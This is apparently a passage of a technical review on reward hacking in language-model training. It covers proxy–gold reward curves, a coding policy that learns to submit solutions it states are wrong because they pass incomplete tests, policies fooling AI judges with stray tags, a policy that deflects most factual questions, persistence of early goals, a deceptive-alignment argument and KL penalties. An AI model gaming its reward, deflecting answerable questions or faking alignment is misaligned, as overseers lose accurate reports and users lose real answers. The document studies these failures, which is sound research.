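They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The peak gain in gold reward followed √(ln M) closely. For the smallest proxy, ln M fitted almost as well (R² of 0.990 against 0.992), but √(ln M) fitted better for the larger ones. These tests used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses, so the law still needs testing on policies trained by reinforcement learning.

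In Aouad and colleagues' proofs, the proxy scores each response at its expected gold reward given the comparisons. Optimising such a proxy harder can stop raising the average gold reward but can't lower it, so a shortage of data produces only a plateau in this model. A fall requires a proxy that overrates responses for which it has little data. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' explanation.

The same rise and fall appears when the reward comes from an AI judge. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions, with GPT-4o mini marking answers against rubrics. Claude Sonnet 4.6 provided the gold score on a separate set of health questions. The gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score, which the training judge gave the same answers, kept rising to 72%. In a similar run on science questions, the gold score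 peaked near step 200 and had fallen 21.5 percentage points by step 600. Yang and colleagues point out that a judge with a constant bias would shift a curve up or down but could not make the gold score fall while the proxy score rises.

With a KL penalty, gold reward may level off instead. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained small Qwen and Llama policies for 600 steps against proxies from the same two families. They put proxy and gold rewards on a common scale and calculated the share of the proxy gain that gold reward did not match:

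1 − (gain in gold reward) / (gain in proxy reward)

In a run with a Qwen policy and a Qwen proxy, gold reward peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat. The unmatched share was already 7% at step 50 and reached 39% at step 600. Across the four pairings of policy and proxy, the unmatched share ended between 41% and 66%.

An unchanged average score can hide serious damage. On a separate test of 300 factual questions, the Llama policy trained against a Llama proxy left 98% unanswered, up from 21% before training. It usually explained how to look up the answer instead. Its share of correct answers fell from 35% to 2%. The Llama proxy rewarded responses that looked diligent and did not check facts, so the policy learned to deflect questions.

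*Rent-Seeking Language Models* attributes the plateau to the KL penalty. The main evidence is an exploratory run with a weaker penalty, in which gold reward fell by 0.067 standard deviations after its peak, compared with at most 0.007 under stronger penalties.

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved that under best-of-n and some related methods, gold reward changes direction at most once as optimisation increases. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They call the familiar rise and fall inevitable, but the theorem doesn't show that. The theorem also covers only selection among responses from a fixed model, so gold reward could change direction more than once when a policy is being trained.

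An inaccurate proxy doesn't always cause the gold reward to fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that adds the same constant to every gold reward. All its scores are wrong, but it ranks responses perfectly, so picking the highest-scoring one never does harm. Whether the gold reward falls depends on whether the errors favour the responses that optimisation makes more common.

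Sometimes gold reward falls from the first measurement. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal reasoning model with GRPO and tested three early checkpoints on 84 questions. Accuracy was 50% at step 15, 44% at step 30 and 33% at step 45, while the proxy reward rose. The KL divergence was still below 0.01, so by that measure the policy had hardly changed. Accuracy may have risen briefly before step 15, and 84 questions give imprecise estimates, but a larger test confirmed the decline. On 320 questions, the finished model was 43 percentage points less accurate than the starting model.

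Gao and colleagues also predicted that if developers repeatedly retrained the reward model on fresh comparisons, and α and β stayed the same, k rounds would add β · d · ln k to the gold reward. At the distance where a single round peaks, four rounds would more than double the gain. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tried four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy. Overoptimisation decreased but did not disappear, and for most methods the improvements got smaller after the third round. Policies that continued training from an earlier round often failed to recover from overoptimisation in that round, a possibility the formula does not account for.

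### What a coding model learned before it hacked

Most of these curves show only scores. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, by Beigi, Jin and Huang, also tracks what a policy can infer about its proxy reward during training. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, a 14-billion-parameter coding model, with GRPO on about 3,200 programming problems. The proxy reward was the share of tests passed in an incomplete test suite with three known weaknesses. The gold reward was the share passed in a complete suite. The policy received only the problems as input.

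In this run, the gold pass rate peaked at 49% near step 100 and then collapsed. The researchers counted a solution as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the proxy and below 0.1 on the gold tests. Sustained hacking, which they defined as hacks making up at least a quarter of solutions at two consecutive evaluations, began near step 164.

Gold performance had therefore been falling for about 60 steps before hacking reached this threshold. During the transition, more solutions passed the incomplete test suite but only some of the tests in the complete one. Much of the early decline probably came from these solutions, which exploited the missing tests without an obvious trick.

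The researchers looked for three abilities, which they together call PRIME (no connection with Prime Intellect):

- **Correctness self-assessment:** judging whether a solution really solves the problem.
- **Proxy recognition:** predicting what the test suite will accept.
- **Exploit reasoning:** identifying how a solution could pass the tests without solving the problem.

At each checkpoint, the researchers showed the policy the same problems and candidate solutions and asked one question about each ability. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the answers from 0 to 5. The researchers also looked for each ability in the network's activations. They averaged the activations separately for high-scoring and low-scoring examples at step 200, took the difference as a direction, and measured how far the activations at other checkpoints pointed in that direction.

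| Ability | Onset in activations (step) | Onset in answers (step) |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness self-assessment | 22 | 27 |
| Proxy recognition | 43 | 47 |
| Exploit reasoning | 96 | 103 |

The first two abilities passed the threshold while the gold pass rate was still rising, and exploit reasoning passed it around when that rate peaked. The researchers used the judges' scores to find the activation directions, so the two columns are not independent evidence.

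The policy's written reasoning also changed. In one example, it solved a sorting problem honestly at step 20. At step 40, it submitted a solution that fooled the tests and described it as correct. By step 140, its reasoning stated that the solution did not sort anything, and it submitted the solution because it would pass the tests. Across a fixed set of hacks, the share of reasoning that defended the solution as correct fell from 82% at step 40 to 14% at step 200, while the share that described it as wrong rose from 11% to 74%. So a policy may start using an exploit by mistake and recognize it only later.

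A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model developed little PRIME and hacked only 8% of the time, while a 7-billion-parameter one hacked 48% of the time. Llama and OLMo base models of similar size to the larger Qwen model ended with nearly the same hack rates as it did. An instruction-tuned Llama model had the highest PRIME score of all (0.82) but hacked at the same rate as the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, 48%, so PRIME does not fully determine how often a model hacks.

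### Forecasts and changes of evaluator

To forecast hacking, the researchers combined the three abilities into one PRIME score, the share of the fixed hacks for which the policy's answers scored at least 4 on all three questions. This score passed 0.35 near step 124, about 40 steps before sustained hacking began.

The PRIME score also carried information about later hacking that the current hack rate did not. Among 200 checkpoints from before the onset of hacking, those with a hack rate below 5% but a high PRIME score had a 37% hack rate 20 steps later, compared with 25% for those that started at 15% to 30% but had a low PRIME score. However, the researchers chose the 0.35 threshold to describe these results and did not fix it in advance. The step numbers are also specific to this setup, since *SimHack* found large differences in onset even between repeats of the same training run.

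The researchers then copied the policy at about step 180, when it was hacking 40% of the time, and continued training each copy with a different reward. Nothing in the policy's input indicated the change.

In three copies, the researchers fixed two of the three weaknesses in the test suite. After 60 more steps, exploits of the remaining weakness made up 49% to 61% of solutions and at least 85% of all hacks. The policy's answers about the remaining exploit improved 12 to 17 steps before it started using that exploit more often. Fixing only the weaknesses a developer sees exploited most often could therefore redirect the policy to another exploit.

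Training on the complete test suite worked much better, cutting the hack rate from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and then to 3%. Honest solutions recovered towards 49%, but the PRIME score stayed at about 0.73. When the researchers restored the faulty tests after 80 steps, sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, whereas it had taken 164 the first time.

This fast return to hacking may not depend on the policy's understanding of the tests. Hacks still made up 3% of its solutions, so about 39% of groups of 16 would contain at least one, and GRPO would reinforce it immediately. A policy with the same hack rate but a low PRIME score would have been a useful comparison.

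Repairing all three weaknesses in the tests left the PRIME score at 0.73, while random rewards lowered it to about 0.15, the level of an honest policy, within 70 steps. Both the repaired tests and the complete suite still reward a policy for understanding what makes a program pass, which may be why neither removed the ability.

### How strong is the evidence for a hidden ability?

The researchers tested whether the activation directions affect behaviour by removing all three from the network's activations. This lowered the hack rate by 26 percentage points, more than removing random directions or ones built from shuffled labels did. Coding accuracy without an evaluator fell only from 61% to 59%, whereas removing a direction associated with coding success reduced it to 44%.

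However, the intervention did not turn hacks into correct solutions. It also reduced the number of solutions that passed the proxy and part of the complete suite, and it increased ordinary failures. Beigi and colleagues therefore treat the intervention as evidence that the directions influence how the policy responds to tests, not as a remedy.

The PRIME scores depend on AI judges, which seem to have marked the answers consistently. When scores were split into high and low, the two judges agreed on 94% of audited examples, and people agreed with the judges on 92%. This agreement shows that the judges read the answers accurately, but the policy might not have considered the same things unprompted.

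One question asks whether "a limited proxy evaluator" would accept the solution, and another asks for a way the solution could pass despite failing the task. The policy can learn from either question that the tests may be incomplete. About a third of the exploit reasoning found with these questions did not appear in the policy's own written reasoning during training. The researchers take this as a sign that written reasoning understates what the policy knows, but a serious concern is that the questions may have prompted some of that knowledge.

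The PRIME score also rose along with misaligned answers to questions unrelated to coding, and explained 77% of the variation between checkpoints. Both increased during training, so the correlation is weak evidence that one causes the other. The PRIME score rose about 45 steps earlier, so it may be useful as a warning, but the earlier rise does not establish causation.

### Is exploitation a late product of training?

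On one reading of the overoptimisation curve, exploitation comes from too much training, so a developer could avoid it by stopping at the gold peak. Visible behaviour partly supports this. Sustained hacking in the coding run began well after the gold peak. In the run with a Qwen policy and a Qwen proxy, formatting accounted for none of the unmatched reward at step 100 and 35% of it at step 600.

The other reading is that the policy starts learning to exploit the proxy while gold reward is still rising. The unmatched share in the same Qwen run was small at step 50, but it shows that the policy was already getting some reward it hadn't earned more than 300 steps before the gold peak. The PRIME results suggest that abilities useful for hacking can also develop early.

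But two of those abilities, checking whether a solution is correct and anticipating what the tests will cover, are also useful for honest programming, so a policy trained only on complete tests might develop them at the same point in training. The reward comparisons reported for PRIME began at step 180, too late to check this. Exploit reasoning is more specific to hacking, and it passed its threshold at step 103 in the answers and step 96 in the activations. The gold peak was near step 100, too close to those steps to show whether it came before or after exploit reasoning.

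There is therefore good evidence that exploit reasoning precedes frequent hacking, but weaker evidence that it precedes the decline in gold reward. Stopping training at the peak would have kept the coding policy with the highest gold pass rate, but that policy's reasoning was already starting to include ways for wrong solutions to pass the tests.

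## Do proxies learned early persist when training changes?

Developers who find a flaw in a reward can fix it and keep training the same policy, but the policy may already have learned a proxy that persists after the fix. In small maze agents, early preferences persist after the goal changes, at least when the new training does not discourage them. The evidence from language models is more limited and more mixed.

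### Why an early goal might last

One version of the argument comes from shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022 to explain how people form values. A shard is an influence on decisions that becomes active in particular situations. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by CHAI, an AI safety centre at Berkeley, gives the example of someone who finds a friend's smile rewarding. The reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke, and those thoughts become a lasting influence on what the person does.

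Turner applied the idea to AI in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), which imagines training a robot to value diamonds. The argument runs as follows:

1. The robot gets a reward for approaching a diamond, and the update strengthens whatever computation led it there. Ideally this is something like "if there is a diamond, move towards it".
2. The robot moves on to harder tasks, such as mazes, with a diamond at the end of each. It uses the existing computation to reach the diamond, so each new reward strengthens that computation again. Skill at mazes helps only in mazes, but every reward involves a diamond.
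3. Because the robot already earns its reward by seeking diamonds, the updates do little to build any other goal. Turner calls this "job security" for the diamond concept, and describes its effect on rival concepts as gradient starvation.

Turner meant this as a hopeful story, in which developers instil a good goal early and it lasts. The same steps would preserve a bad goal, such as approaching anything shiny. Turner therefore suggests replacing the diamond with other objects early in training and penalising the robot for approaching them.

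The policy gradient supports the third step, because responses that all earn the same reward produce no update. But the growth rule for competing behaviours implies that any sampled behaviour that earns more than the proxy will eventually overtake it. The argument therefore applies only while the early proxy earns as much as the alternatives.

Evan Hubinger described a way around this condition in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022). Suppose a model learns a crude proxy early and has adopted it as a long-term goal by the time it understands that it is in training. It would then do whatever the developers reward, to keep training from changing its goal. Because it would earn the same reward whatever its goal was, further updates would have almost no tendency to change that goal. This argument is theoretical, and the maze experiments below don't test it because their agents are far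 too simple to reason about training.

### Whether the route matters

Shard theory's claim depends partly on how path-dependent training is. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (Vivek Hebbar and Hubinger, 2022) defines path dependence as how sensitive a model's behaviour is to the details of its training. If path dependence is high, the order in which a network learns features affects the finished model, and developers can learn a lot by inspecting the network midway through training. If it is low, training reaches much the same solution regardless of the path, and early proxies are temporary.

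The evidence is mixed on whether what a network learns early affects its final behaviour. Hubinger cites copies of BERT, an early language model, that generalised very differently after fine-tuning on the same data. Repeated runs of reinforcement learning also often end with very different results. In grokking, however, a network trained on arithmetic performs badly on new problems for a long time and then settles on an exact algorithm, and whatever it learned earlier seems not to matter. Hubinger also cites Mingard and colleagues, who found that gradient descent arrives at particular solutions about as often as randomly sampling networks and keeping only those that perform well.

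Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence, while the joint article with Hebbar is mostly agnostic. A commenter on the article pointed out that path dependence probably varies between training methods, so developers might be able to choose how much they get. The mechanisms Hebbar and Hubinger list also allow for variation, since early features may block the learning of later ones in some networks, while in others a more efficient solution learned later may replace them.

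Much of this evidence is about whether repeated runs agree with each other, which doesn't settle whether early proxies last. Every run could learn the same proxy early and keep it, and the runs would then agree even though what they learned early had shaped them all.

### The CoinRun experiments

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) showed that agents can keep a proxy when the environment changes after training. Its best-known example is the coin collector described earlier, which played a simple video game called CoinRun. In training, the agent earned 10 points for reaching a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent kept going to the old spot.

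The agent paid some attention to the coin. Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent would miss the coin if it were invisible and the agent could reach it only by accident, and their agent missed it somewhat less often.

They then trained a series of agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Randomising just 2% of the levels greatly improved the outcome, and randomising more improved it further. With 2% randomised, an agent that always ran right would have lost at most 2% of the available reward, or 0.2 points per level on average, but this small, consistent loss was enough for training to favour pursuing the coin.

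Another of their agents was harder to correct. It learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and it went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. The researchers then trained other agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner. These agents still used location as a proxy unless the region was quite large.

The mix of levels stayed fixed throughout training in all of these runs, so the 2% figure measures how much variety keeps an agent from learning to rely on the proxy. An agent that had already spent millions of steps running right might need more variety to unlearn the habit, or it might only need more training time.

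### Training maze agents on one goal and then another

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) changed the goal partway through training. Their agents moved around 8 × 8 mazes, seeing each maze as an image. They earned 1 point for reaching the goal object and lost 0.1 for every other step, and an episode ended after 200 steps if the agent had not reached the goal. The objects came in three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring), for 12 combinations.

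Brown and Young first trained one agent on each of the 12 objects for 3 million steps, using PPO. They then trained copies of each agent for another 3 million steps on each of the eight objects that were red or black. They left out the blue objects at this stage because the network receives red and blue in equivalent ways. This gave 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two, for a total of 108 in the main analysis.

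The researchers tested which objects the agents had come to prefer by putting two in each maze and recording which one the agent reached first. For these tests, they added a new colour and two new shapes, making 24 objects and 276 possible pairs, and ran each agent 100 times on every pair.

Nothing in training required the agents to have consistent preferences between objects they had never seen together. To check for consistency, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, using the same Bradley-Terry formula as reward models. They fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the agent's preferred object in the rest. Excluding near-ties, the predictions were correct for 89.73% of the held-out pairs. This average covers a larger set of 298 agents, some of which trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. The agents therefore behaved as if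 they had fairly stable preferences, so it makes sense to ask where those preferences came from.

Shape usually outweighed colour. Crosses had the strongest influence and black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the weakest. An agent trained on a red cross mainly pursued crosses, although one trained on a red diamond mainly pursued red objects. Langosco and colleagues had found that a maze agent trained on yellow lines favoured colour, choosing a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. The feature an agent learns evidently depends on the particular objects and how they look on screen.

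**First-stage preferences persisted through the second stage.** An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, although it hadn't been rewarded for either in 3 million steps. Across all the two-stage agents, a feature that appeared only in the first goal ended with a much higher score than in matched agents never trained on it.

When the goals in the two training stages shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and added little preference for the new one. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross came to value red more in the second stage, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did.

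The order of the goals mattered when they shared a feature. The agents often valued crosses much less when the cross was in the second goal than when it was in the first. When the goals had nothing in common, Brown and Young found no strong effect of order.

The second stage of training for these 108 agents, however, never put the old goal in the maze. An agent that still preferred blue diamonds lost no reward for it, because there were none to pursue. The experiment shows that old preferences persist when the new training neither rewards nor penalizes them, but it doesn't show how long they would last if pursuing them reduced reward. Brown and Young also trained each agent only once, relying on the large number of combinations to average out random variation between runs.

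### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a small model of how preferences form, which they call latent policy gradients. It simulates how training would change ten numbers, one for each colour and shape, instead of the network's 4.8 million parameters.

The value of an object is

v = φ · S w

Here φ lists the object's features, w holds the ten numbers, and S is a table that sets how quickly each feature gains value and how far learning about one feature spills over to others. The simulation then works like this:

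1. All ten numbers start at the same value.
2. The model predicts that an agent alone with its goal will reach it with probability σ(v).
3. It adjusts w by gradient ascent to raise this probability, with a bonus for remaining somewhat uncertain. The bonus has a weight τ, and it stops v from rising beyond 1/τ.
4. If there is a second goal, the simulation continues from the numbers that the first one left.
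5. For a test maze, the model calculates the values of both objects and converts them into the probabilities of reaching one, the other or neither.

Brown and Young adjusted S, τ and the starting value to make these predictions match the behaviour of real agents as closely as possible. They fitted 57 settings in total, all shared across agents.

When the goal is the only object in the maze, the numbers change at the rate

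(1 − τv) · σ(v) · (1 − σ(v)) · Sᵀφ

The first factor falls to zero when v reaches 1/τ, so learning stops once the goal is valuable enough, whichever features supply the value. The last factor limits the updates to the features of the current goal and any features linked to them in S.

To see how this produces the results above in a simplified case, suppose all features are equally easy to learn, nothing spills over, every number starts at zero, and learning stops when the goal's value is 1.

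| Training | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Red diamond and red cross together | 0.67 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

After training on the red diamond, red is worth 0.50, so a red cross is worth 0.50 before the second stage begins. Red and cross share the remaining 0.50 equally, so the cross ends at 0.25, half the value it would have had without the first stage. The diamond keeps its full value because it doesn't appear in the second stage. Turner's argument relies on this same blocking effect.

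The fitted version also accounts for the exceptions to the rule about shape. Its table implies that, when values start at zero, training on a red cross adds about twice as much value to crosses as to red, but training on a red diamond adds about a quarter more to red than to diamonds.

### How well the model predicts new agents

Brown and Young measured the error of each prediction as the KL divergence between observed and predicted outcomes, so lower is better. They compared their model with one that trains on both goals at once, one that uses only the last goal, and one that gives every outcome an equal chance.

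| Model | Error on held-out training sequences | Error on two-stage agents after fitting only to one-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| Both goals at once | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| Last goal only | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Equal chances | 0.368 | 0.378 |

Ignoring the first goal makes the predictions much worse, which is strong evidence that early training matters. Ignoring the order makes very little difference on held-out sequences. The last column is a better test of order, because the first three models differ only in how they handle a second stage of training. In that column, accounting for order reduces the error by about 8%.

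So these agents' preferences depend heavily on which goals they trained on, but only a little on which came first. Brown and Young draw a similar conclusion, and suggest that their model may not yet fully capture the effects of order. The simplified table helps show why order effects are hard to detect. Training on the two red objects together, or one after the other in either order, gives fairly similar values.

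On the data used to fit it, the model closes about 89% of the gap between the error from assuming equal chances and the lowest error possible for any model that adds up separate feature values. It picked the preferred object 87.71% of the time on the same data. That figure fell to 79.03% when Brown and Young left out the chance of reaching neither object.

### What mazes can show about language models

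Brown and Young call their setting a toy one, and it differs from RLHF in several ways that limit what it can show. The agents started from random weights, whereas a language model already has many concepts and habits when reinforcement learning begins. Every object was a neat combination of one colour and one shape. The rewards were also correct at both stages, so the agents never learned to exploit a faulty one.

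The reasoning behind blocking may still apply here. Suppose a policy learned to pad its answers under a flawed reward model, and developers then replace the reward model. If the new reward does not depend on length, padded and concise answers will receive the same reward, and the maze results suggest that the padding could remain. If the new reward is lower for padded answers, the padding should fade, as long as the policy still samples some concise answers.

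Results on language models fit this distinction fairly well. Many of Mishra and colleagues' models largely stopped choosing option A once doing so reduced their reward, but in two runs the tendency persisted on questions outside the new training, where it was not penalised. Wolf and colleagues' results give less reason for optimism, because their policies often failed to recover from earlier overoptimisation even after the researchers had retrained the reward model.

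### Tests of persistence in language models

In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) came closest to a two-stage test with different second stages. They started with a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on 3,000 synthetic texts about compassion for animals. They fine-tuned copies on 5,000 examples of either helpful answers or computer code, then scored all three models on moral questions about animals.

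The starting model, a Llama model trained on compassion texts, scored 60.2%. Its score fell to 35.7% after further training on helpful answers, but didn't change significantly after training on code (65.2%). Training on helpful answers, which are closer to ordinary conversation than code is, therefore eroded the value much more. The comparison used only 30 questions and a single AI judge. It also lacked a Llama model trained without the compassion texts, so some of the starting score may not come from them.

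Reinforcement learning weakened the earlier value more. After GRPO on 1,500 prompts, the model trained for helpfulness scored 15.4% and the one trained on code scored 30.3% on a larger, multilingual set of questions. The starting model's score on that set works out to about 44%. Even training on code therefore seems to have weakened the value, which counts against Seawell and colleagues' broader conclusion that code training preserves such values.

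They also cite work by Tice and colleagues, who found that adding texts about well-behaved AI to pretraining cut a measure of misalignment from 45% to 9%, though later training dampened the effect. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025) goes further and proposes building values into the training data from the first token. According to the paper, it is plausible that undesirable traits would then develop less easily, which is shard theory's claim applied to good values.

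Early patterns in pretraining may be less durable than that proposal assumes. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) compared checkpoints of several models to see whether they gave in to users in the same situations. Between neighbouring checkpoints, its measure of continuity was mostly between 0.01 and 0.13 during pretraining, but between 0.65 and 0.99 during later training in the OLMo and Tülu 3 families. Later training usually changes a model much less, which may explain part of the difference.

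One OLMo model's overall rate of giving way was 0.42 at the end of pretraining and 0.37 and 0.41 in its two finished versions, although the situations in which it gave way had changed. A developer who tracked only the overall rate might wrongly conclude that an early habit had persisted.

Model size may also affect how much early learning persists. In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026), models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters often forgot the first kind of data when they trained on a second. Experiments on small models may therefore underestimate how much larger ones retain.

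A model can also lose a behaviour but retain something that helps it relearn that behaviour. *Lost but not erased* (2026) trained speech models on one language and then switched them to another, to imitate children adopted abroad. The models lost all measurable ability in the first language, but they relearned its sound contrasts faster than models never trained on it. The paper traced this advantage to the early stages of processing. The coding policy that returned to hacking in 22 steps after a period of accurate tests may be a similar case, although it had never completely stopped hacking.

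None of these studies trains a language model on two rewards in both orders, as Brown and Young did with mazes. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) proposes such an experiment, with human feedback in one stage and rewards for task completion alone in the other. In its mathematical model, a learner that retains all its experience needs about as many contrary observations to reverse a disposition as it needed supporting ones to form it. To apply the experiment to early proxies, researchers would need two versions of the second stage, one that penalises relying on the proxy and one that neither rewards nor penalises it.

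## What does a KL penalty to the starting model prevent?

Developers can't list every exploit a policy might learn, so many of them limit how far it can move from the starting model. A KL penalty is larger when the policy makes a habit of something the starting model rarely did than when the behaviour was already common. It therefore works better against rare exploits than against padding, which the starting model already produces often.

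### The best policy under a penalty

With a penalty, training maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r is the proxy reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the objective comes from control theory, and researchers began using it for language models in 2019. If the policy could take any form at all, the best one would be

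π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Each response starts with its probability under the reference model, which the formula multiplies by a factor that grows with the reward. As β approaches zero, the policy concentrates on the highest-scoring responses that the reference model could have produced (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026).

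The growth rule for competing behaviours gave almost the same expression, p_i(0) · e^(r_i · t), so the best policy under a penalty of strength β is the mixture that unpenalised training reaches at time 1/β. With the penalty added to the growth rule, the policy passes through the same mixtures, but more and more slowly. At time t, it has the mixture that unpenalised training reaches at time (1 − e^(−βt))/β. If β is 0.1, 10 units of penalised training take the policy as far as 6.3 units of unpenalised training would, and 30 units take it as far as 9.5 would. The policy never gets further than 10 unpenalised units would take it.

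The table applies this to the four behaviours, with the same gold rewards as before: 0.6 for good answers, 0.5 for padded ones, 0 for the exploit and 0.2 for everything else.

| β | Good answers | Padded answers | Rare exploit | All else | Average gold reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.0% | 20.0% | 0.1% | 49.9% | 0.38 | 0 |
| 1 | 32.8% | 26.7% | 0.2% | 40.4% | 0.41 | 0.02 |
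| 0.1 | 16.2% | 79.6% | 2.9% | 1.3% | 0.50 | 1.05 |
| 0.025 | 0.0% | 6.3% | 93.7% | 0.0% | 0.03 | 6.34 |

With β at 0.1, fewer than 3% of responses use the exploit, but four in five are padded. This is because making a behaviour certain requires a KL divergence of ln(1/p), where p is its starting probability. That is 1.6 for padding and 6.9 for the exploit, so multiplying by β gives penalties of 0.16 and 0.69 points of reward. Always padding would raise the average proxy reward by 0.31 points, well above its penalty, but always using the exploit would raise it by 0.51, which is below its penalty. The exploit becomes more common than padding only when β falls below 0.2/ln(200), or about 0.038.

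The share of good answers peaks at 35%, when β is about 0.4. The average gold reward is highest when β is about 0.13, but 71% of responses are padded at that value. A developer who tuned the penalty on gold reward alone would therefore choose a policy that usually pads.

### Is a penalty the same as stopping early?

In 2022, Gao and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy with several KL penalty strengths. The gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from the starting model. A stronger penalty made the gold reward level off sooner but didn't change the curve relating reward to distance, so it had much the same effect as stopping training early. The growth rule predicts this result.

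The penalty also increased the proxy reward at a given KL divergence without increasing the gold reward, so it widened the gap between them. It may have done this by discouraging changes that increased divergence without earning any reward. The policy could then get more proxy reward for the same divergence, but the extra reward came from the reward model's errors. Gao and colleagues warned that these results might depend heavily on their training settings.

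Later experiments suggest that they do. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen2.5 policies trained on three kinds of reward, with and without a penalty. The results for general instructions are win rates against reference answers, and the other results are accuracy on grade-school maths.

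| Reward | Policy size (parameters) | Starting model | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, general instructions | 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% |
| Reward model, general instructions | 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% |
| Reward model, general instructions | 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% |
| AI judge, maths | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| AI judge, maths | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
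| Automatic check, maths | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| Automatic check, maths | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |

The researchers used early stopping in all the reward-model runs, so the penalty must have done something that early stopping did not. Part of its advantage may come from tuning, because they tried several penalty strengths and kept the best, while the unpenalised runs had no equivalent setting to tune.

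The penalty made the largest difference in the AI judge run with the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, where accuracy collapsed without it. A policy fooled the judge with surplus brackets and invented tags. The penalty should discourage this kind of exploit, because a starting model would hardly ever write such text. With the automatic check, which was harder to fool, the penalty lowered the smaller policy's accuracy by eight percentage points.

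But a penalty doesn't always prevent a policy from fooling a judge. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models to imitate the scores of a much larger gold judge, then used these models as judges to train policies. When the judges scored responses without reasoning first, the policies hacked them to a similar degree at every penalty coefficient from 0.001 to 0.1. The researchers left the penalty out of their main runs because it didn't improve the results.

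These coefficients may have been too small. GRPO divides the advantages by the standard deviation of a group's rewards, but it doesn't divide the penalty. If the standard deviation is 0.2, as it is at the start of the four-behaviour example, a coefficient of 0.1 has the effect of 0.02 on the original reward scale, which is weak enough in that example for the exploit to take over. The effective penalty weakens further as the rewards in a group become more alike.

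No single KL divergence seems to be safe for every model, either. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) trained Pythia models with an objective that had no reference model. The 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimised severely at divergences that the models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters tolerated. With a well-tuned KL penalty, the divergence grew slowly after an initial rise and training stayed stable, but the result was sensitive to the penalty's coefficient.

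### Tight penalties and easy features

A penalty strong enough to prevent overoptimisation might also change which features the policy learns. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) studied this with DPO and two related methods. DPO's formula is derived from the penalised optimum above, so its β plays the same role. The researchers trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of β, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with human ones.

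When β was low, which lets the policy move far from the starting model, the win rate usually peaked after the first quarter of the data. It then fell while the KL divergence kept growing. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, overoptimised almost immediately.

Rafailov and colleagues measured how much each trained model relied on length. They calculated how much more probable training had made each of the model's summaries, then checked how much of the variation in these increases could be explained by length. Length explained more of it in smaller models and when the KL penalty was strong. They suggest that a model relies more on simple features when it has limited capacity or is kept close to the starting model.

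The formula for the optimum doesn't predict this effect of the penalty. At the optimum, the logarithm of π*/π_ref equals r/β minus a constant for each prompt. Changing β rescales the differences in this log ratio between responses to a prompt, but it shouldn't change the share of them that length explains. So the effect must come from how the policies learned. A strong penalty may end useful learning when the policy has picked up the easy features and little else.

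This is a reason to be careful with strong penalties, but the evidence is limited. The measure is length's share of the change, and under a strong penalty the whole change is small, so these policies did not necessarily write the longest summaries. The experiments also used small models and no reinforcement learning. The later win rates and accuracies don't separate length from quality, so they don't show whether penalised reinforcement learning has the same effect. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between win rate and divergence, but the policies still overoptimised.

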